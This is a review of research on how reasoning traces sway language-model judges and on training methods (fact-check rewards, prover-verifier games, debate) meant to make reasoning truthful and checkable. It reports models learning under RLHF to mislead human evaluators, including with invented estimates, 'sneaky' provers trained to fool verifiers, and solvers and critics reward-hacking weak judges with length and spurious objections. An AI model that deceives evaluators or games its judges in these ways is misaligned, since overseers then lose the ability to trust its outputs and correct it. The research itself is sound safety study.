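The experiment measures only how often models give up right answers, so it can't show whether thinking would also help them accept good corrections. The risk is greatest in systems where open-weight models pass their full traces to one another, because the major vendors usually hide raw thinking.

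### Full arguments and blunt assertions

Kim and Khashabi tested both kinds of change. They had eight models answer multiple-choice questions, then challenged each answer with a different one from another model. About half of the challenges gave the correct answer. Some challenges contained only the other answer, some added about half of the reasoning for it, and some added all of the reasoning.

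| Challenge | Model gave up a wrong answer for the right one | Model gave up a right answer for a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 31.7% | 16.4% |
| Part of the reasoning | 51.9% | 34.3% |
| Full reasoning | 66.4% | 45.2% |
| "The answer should be C." | 92.9% | 75.7% |

Fuller reasoning made models switch answers more often, whether the reasoning was right or wrong. They switched 24.1% of the time for a bare answer, 43.3% for partial reasoning and 56.1% for full reasoning. But the gap between switches to right answers and switches to wrong ones also grew, from about 15 points to 21, so the reasoning carried some information about which side was right. In a sample of the rebuttals with full reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash also tended to score the reasoning higher in the ones that succeeded.

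A casual "The answer should be C." worked better than any of this, though it gave no reasons. The answer-only challenge also named a different answer, but it asked the model to assess that answer and take its earlier analysis into account. The casual version sounded like a user correcting a mistake. Chat models are known to tend to agree with users, which researchers call sycophancy.

When Kim and Khashabi instead presented the two answers side by side and asked which was more accurate, the models abandoned 56% of their wrong answers and 31% of their right ones. That gap of nearly 25 points was the largest of any format. Some proposals for debate between models rely on a similar comparison.

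### When the judge reasons too

Most of the judges discussed so far answered without reasoning first. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had small Qwen3 models pick the better of two responses, with reasoning turned on or off. Reasoning raised the 4B model's accuracy by about 10 points. It also made the model less sensitive to length. When the researchers padded the worse response, the model's consistency score was 73.9 without reasoning and 83.5 with it.

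Zhao, Li and colleagues found a similar benefit. With thinking turned on, models gave up right answers 3.4 points less often when they read an argument alone, and 10.4 points less often when they also read the persuader's thinking. Thinking also made models more persuasive when they were the ones arguing.

Thinking doesn't always protect AI judges from being misled. In one of the paper's examples, the models were asked which animals' influenza viruses have caused most pandemics, and the persuader argued for humans. The second model's thinking repeated the persuader's point that a virus must adapt to humans before it can cause a pandemic. It then answered "humans", because it had replaced the question of where the viruses came from with a different one.

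*Thinking in a Crowd* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured this weakness by adding a misleading statement to science questions. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by 10 to 12 points with thinking off and by 16 to 19 with it on. The model still scored higher with thinking on (77% to 80%, against 74% to 76%), but it had lost most of its advantage. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found that on a graduate economics exam, an irrelevant passage harmed models that reason by default as much as it harmed models with no reasoning mode.

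Text that only imitates reasoning can also mislead a judge. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Evaluting Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*, put phrases such as "wait" or "let me think" between a right option and a wrong one. Judges' accuracy on factual questions typically fell by 2 to 9 points, and reasoning models changed their choices more often than ordinary models did. With longer fake arguments for the wrong option, reasoning models were misled less than ordinary ones on factual questions but more on matters of preference. Because the study compared different models, training may explain some of the differences.

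The same caution applies to *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026). Eight of the nine reasoning models in the study stuck to correct answers more consistently than GPT-4o when a user repeatedly pushed back. But suggesting a specific wrong answer was one of the two most effective tactics against every model.

### How AI judges compare with human readers

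Both people and models tend to accept more right answers and more wrong ones when they see an argument. In Si and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT's explanations had this effect on people. In Kim and Khashabi's experiment, full reasoning raised models' acceptance of right challenges by 35 points and of wrong ones by 29. The arguments still helped both groups somewhat to tell right from wrong, but the tasks differ too much to say which group is more gullible. Both groups also have trouble with a story that is consistent but invented, like the one about Amanda Kessel.

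Length impresses people too, but a person would presumably notice that several hundred random tokens mean nothing. So far, only models have been shown to find an argument more convincing with gibberish attached. A person also seems very unlikely to reject nearly every answer because the reasoning opened with facts about the Earth.

When a benchmark uses a single judge, that judge's weaknesses also affect every verdict, whereas different readers make different mistakes. If the judge supplies rewards during training, the new model can learn to exploit those weaknesses.

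### Judges that know the answer

A judge that can answer the question itself doesn't have to rely on the argument. Suppose that it knows the answer and uses that knowledge with probability *k*, and otherwise accepts a wrong answer with probability *w* because the text is convincing. Then:

wrong answers accepted = (1 − *k*) × *w*

Suppose reasoning raises *w*, the chance that a judge accepts a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one, from 50% to 80%. A judge that knows the right answer to 10% of the questions will then accept 72% of wrong answers instead of 45%. A judge that knows 80% will accept 16% instead of 10%. Both rates rise by the same factor, but the second judge's rises by fewer percentage points because it can be fooled on only 20% of the questions.

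In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) compared how three models judged 4,530 short written answers about solar-cell research with and without seeing the correct answer.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted without the key | Wrong answers accepted with the key |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.1% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.7% | 10.3% |
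| Qwen3-8B | 58.0% | 17.0% |

Without the answer key, both Qwen models ranked the worst of six systems first, although it answered from memory and was right only 4.2% of the time. Opus did much better but still accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers from a system that had queried a database. Han and colleagues didn't vary whether the judges saw any reasoning, so their results concern what the judges knew, not whether reasoning persuaded them.

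The formula also assumes that a judge uses what it knows, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected most of DeepSeek's wrong answers when it saw them alone, then accepted most of them after reading the reasoning. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that models that answer questions well aren't necessarily good judges of other answers. The link between the two abilities became much stronger when the judge answered the question first and used its own answer as the reference. This should also limit the effect of a persuasive argument, provided that the judge commits to its answer before reading the argument.

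A judge's own beliefs help only if they are true. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) gave judges reference answers that conflicted with what the models had learned. The judges often disregarded the references and graded by their own beliefs, even when the prompts were written to prevent this. Those references were deliberately wrong, but a judge with a false belief could overrule a correct reference in the same way. Models also often share the same errors, so a judge may accept a false answer without any persuasion.

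## Can training or debate make reasoning more truthful and easier to judge?

Developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding only the final answer, so training doesn't penalize false steps when the answer is right. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 got right and R1 got wrong, and traced most of R1's errors to false steps in its reasoning.

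This reward also teaches a model little about questions it usually gets wrong. A common method, GRPO, samples several answers to each question and makes the better-than-average ones more likely. If a model has a 5% chance of being right and samples eight answers, all eight will be wrong about 66% of the time. None is then better than average, so the model learns nothing from the question. Li and Ng point out that a wrong answer doesn't become less likely if the model gives it every time.

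Another common reward is human approval. People rate a model's responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and training makes the first model more likely to write responses the reward model scores highly. If the raters can't tell whether an answer is true, this training rewards whatever convinces them.

### Raters who can't check

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested approval training on two tasks. In one, a small Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Human evaluators who could consult the story had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote short programs and evaluators had ten minutes to test them. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

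| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general human preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely made the models more accurate. Before training, the story model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves, which made the errors easier to spot. After training, its arguments were more consistent. In one of these later arguments, the model invented economic estimates to support a claim about open-access journals, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

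Much of this may come from flaws in the training setup. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model never received the stories. When they reran one of the two story setups with full stories, a newer model and chain-of-thought prompting, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Wen's team replied that limited information is a realistic feature of human evaluation. Nobody has repeated the human evaluation with the corrected setup, so it's unclear how persuasive the new model's remaining errors would be.

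I think the original result still describes a real situation, though a narrower one than its title suggests.

A person who rates an answer about an obscure fact without looking it up is in much the same position as a reward model that was not given the story. In the corrected run, where the evidence was available, the same kind of reward trained the model to answer correctly.

A later test also found a drawback to approval training. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), the training raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction score to above 80%. In one of the paper's benchmarks, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language measured: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and true statements chosen to mislead.

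### Rewarding supported claims

Chen and colleagues, who had found that R1 and QwQ made more unsupported claims than related models, also tried to train a model out of the habit. They taught Llama-3.1-8B to reason before writing long answers, then built a similar automated fact-check into its reward. If an answer makes *T* claims and the evidence supports *F* of them, the reward is:

reward = *F* / (*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ*B*

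The first term rewards precision and the second rewards detail. *B* discourages irrelevant answers. It is 1 if a judge model rates the answer better than one by the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count.

| What the reward included | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
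| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |

The third row has the best precision and the least useful answers. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes is said he is an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Chen and colleagues chose the version in the fourth row as their main model, so its reward gives no weight to detail.

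That model made fewer claims overall (about 40 per answer instead of 46), but more of them had support and the number of unsupported ones halved, so the improvement didn't come only from saying less. By contrast, the first stage of training, in which the model only imitated good examples, raised precision to 55.9% but cut supported claims to 17.5 per answer.

Software did all the fact-checking in both training and the final test, and no people checked the results. The reward covered only the answer, so false statements in the chain of thought carried no penalty. The experiment therefore shows that training can make answers more factual, but not that it made the reasoning more truthful.

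### Rewarding each step

Li and Ng applied the reward to the reasoning itself. Gekhman and colleagues had suggested something similar after finding that traces with verified facts led to slightly better answers. The method uses questions that come with relevant Wikipedia passages:

1. The model writes several chains of thought and answers for each question.
2. A checking model scores each sentence of the reasoning: 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it, and 0 otherwise.
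3. The response earns 1 point for a right answer, plus its average sentence score.
4. Training makes above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely, with two exceptions. It discourages contradicted sentences in good responses and encourages supported sentences in bad ones.

The fourth step lets the model learn from a true reasoning step even when its answer is wrong. Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 of these questions and 8,000 maths problems. The share of its TruthfulQA answers that a judge model rated truthful rose from 38.2% to 58.4%. On HaluEval-QA, where the model must pick the correct one of two answers, accuracy rose from 48.0% to 83.0%. The method also beat training on the same data with a reward for answers alone. Responses were about as long under both methods, but with the step-by-step reward the reasoning contained more supported statements.

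The size of the gain on HaluEval-QA is hard to interpret. Guessing should give about 50%, yet a distilled version of R1 scored only 11.6%. Something besides missing knowledge must have lowered its score, perhaps replies that gave no usable choice, and some of Qwen's improvement may have come from avoiding such problems. On TruthfulQA, a model can avoid untruthful answers by claiming less. The main results don't separate abstentions from right answers, so they don't show how much of the gain came from answering more questions correctly.

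Rewarding true reasoning steps also doesn't ensure that the model's answer depends on them. A model could learn to write accurate sentences about a topic even when its answer is fixed before it writes them.

### Comparing reasoning with a direct answer

Reasoning can lead a model to get a question wrong that it would have got right by answering directly. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured this on TriviaQA. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B corrected wrong direct answers on 11.7% of the questions but replaced right answers with wrong ones on 7.5%. For the 32B model, the figures were 10.2% and 6.3%. Some of these changes would probably happen if a model just answered twice.

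In one case, the model correctly answered Australia when asked which country administers Christmas Island. With reasoning on, it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom.

To discourage this, Wang and colleagues had the model answer each training question eight times, six times with reasoning and twice without. A right answer scored 1 point and any other response scored −1, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. They then trained the model by comparing each answer's score with the average for all eight.

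If three of the six reasoned answers and both direct answers are right, the reasoned answers average 0 points, but the whole group averages 0.25. A right reasoned answer then beats the average by 0.75 points instead of 1, and a wrong one falls short by 1.25. If both direct answers are wrong, the group average drops to −0.25, and a right reasoned answer beats it by 1.25. The model therefore learns to reason in ways that improve on its direct answers.

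Wang and colleagues' training raised average accuracy across six sets of factual questions, with reasoning on, from 22.8% to 25.5% for Qwen3-4B and from 27.6% to 29.6% for Qwen3-8B. Ordinary training on reasoned answers alone raised it only to 23.3% and 27.9%. Wang and colleagues had selected training questions on which reasoning made a clear difference. When they used random questions instead, the 4B model gained almost nothing.

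The main results give only accuracy, and higher accuracy doesn't establish that the models made fewer false statements. The reward gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so guessing is always the better strategy. Wrong answers fell by two or three points if the models already answered every question before training, but may have risen if the models used to abstain on some.

### Solutions that a weaker model can check

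Training can also aim to make reasoning easier to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) first shows that rewarding only right answers can make checking harder. As a GPT-4-family model trained this way on school maths problems, its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, though its answers were still right. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

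Kirchner and colleagues then trained two models against each other. A prover writes solutions, and a much smaller verifier scores how likely they are to be right. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using problems with known answers and solutions from earlier rounds.
2. The prover practices two roles. In its "helpful" role, it earns rewards for right solutions that convince the verifier. In its "sneaky" role, it earns them for wrong solutions that do.

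Ideally, the result would be both complete and sound. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are all right and the verifier accepts them all. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, however cleverly a prover presents it. The acceptance rates *R* and *W* would then be 100% and 0%, respectively.

Real models only approach this, but the verifier became harder to fool over successive rounds. People also judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately as training went on. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and more often right. But the same training also made the sneaky solutions harder for people to catch, according to a pilot study that the researchers consider potentially flawed.

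The gain in clarity came with a loss of accuracy, which Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The helpful prover was about 60% accurate, compared with about 80% for a model trained only for right answers, according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026). Kim and Lee avoid most of this loss by having one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution in a form that a verifier can check, keeping the same answer. In their test, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the rewritten solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the original method. They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to judge.

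A rewritten solution is a post-hoc explanation, so it may not show how the solver reached its answer. That matters little in maths if a reader can check every step, but a small verifier can't check a recalled date this way.

### Two sides before a less informed judge

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers over several rounds, and a judge who knows less than they do picks a winner. The debaters can respond to each other, unlike models that write separate explanations for and against an answer. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

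*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) tested debate with questions about stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. The debaters could support their arguments with verified quotations. The researchers repeated each debate with the answers' positions swapped, in case judges favored one position. Debate helped both people and weaker models find the right answer, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. Persuasiveness can therefore help judges find the truth when both debaters are persuasive and the judge can see real evidence.

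Researchers usually compare debate with a single persuader, called a consultant, who argues for one assigned answer, right or wrong. The judge can question the consultant but doesn't hear from an opponent.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats on factual questions about little-known science and technology. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or only concerned exploratory research. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges weren't experts, and about half started with a false general belief about the topic.

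Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. With a single persuader, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The persuader argued for the truth about half the time, so judges must have accepted false claims roughly as readily as true ones.

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is weaker evidence for debate than it looks, because judges who abandoned their first beliefs and tossed a coin between the two options would have reached 50%. The percentages imply about 92 judges, which puts the margin of error on the final 57.6% at about 10 points. The debate clearly moved people away from false beliefs, but this group alone doesn't show that it left them more accurate than chance. Adding people who read a debate before discussing it in a group gives a firmer result of 61.3%. Among those at least 75% confident after the debate, 74% were right.

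An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), found higher accuracy, with human judges right 70.1% of the time after GPT-4o debated factual claims with itself. Every kind of judge in the study, including AI judges, was more accurate with debate than with a single persuader.

Carro and colleagues got less consistent results with AI judges. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could be chance. The accuracy of Google's small Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of these judges were already right on most questions before the debates, so their accuracy had less room to rise than to fall.

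### Is it harder to defend a lie?

Debate depends on the assumption that false claims are harder to defend than true ones against an informed opponent. If a judge picks the true side with probability *q*, a debater arguing for the truth wins with probability *q*, and one arguing for a falsehood wins with probability 1 − *q*. Training debaters to win therefore favors the truth only if *q* is above one half. If *q* is 57.6%, the truthful side would win about 58 debates in 100 and the false side about 42, which is a fairly weak incentive to be truthful.

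The opponent must also know something that the judge doesn't. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier tests of debate and reports that results were positive when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, and more mixed when they didn't. In one of those tests, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

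This is a serious limit for closed-book questions. If both debaters are copies of a model that has learned a false date, the one assigned to defend the true date may have no good evidence for it.

Carro and colleagues also found some evidence against the assumption itself. They had panels of AI judges, some with planted false beliefs, discuss their verdicts after a debate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 disagreed, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, lone judges gave up right answers 18.7% of the time and corrected wrong ones 25.8% of the time. The copies may have held the planted false beliefs more firmly, so this isn't a clean test of whether lies are easier to defend.

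### Training with a critic

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used debate to train a model rather than just to inform a judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash both solved maths problems and, in a separate role, criticized the solutions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read the solution and the criticism and judged whether the answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's eight verdicts in its favor, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

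Without a critic, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts became less reliable. With a critic, the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held up. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. The critic's effect on peak accuracy was small, but the added stability matters more because developers who lack the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

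The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit criticisms to 150 words, which sometimes left too little room for a clear explanation. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.
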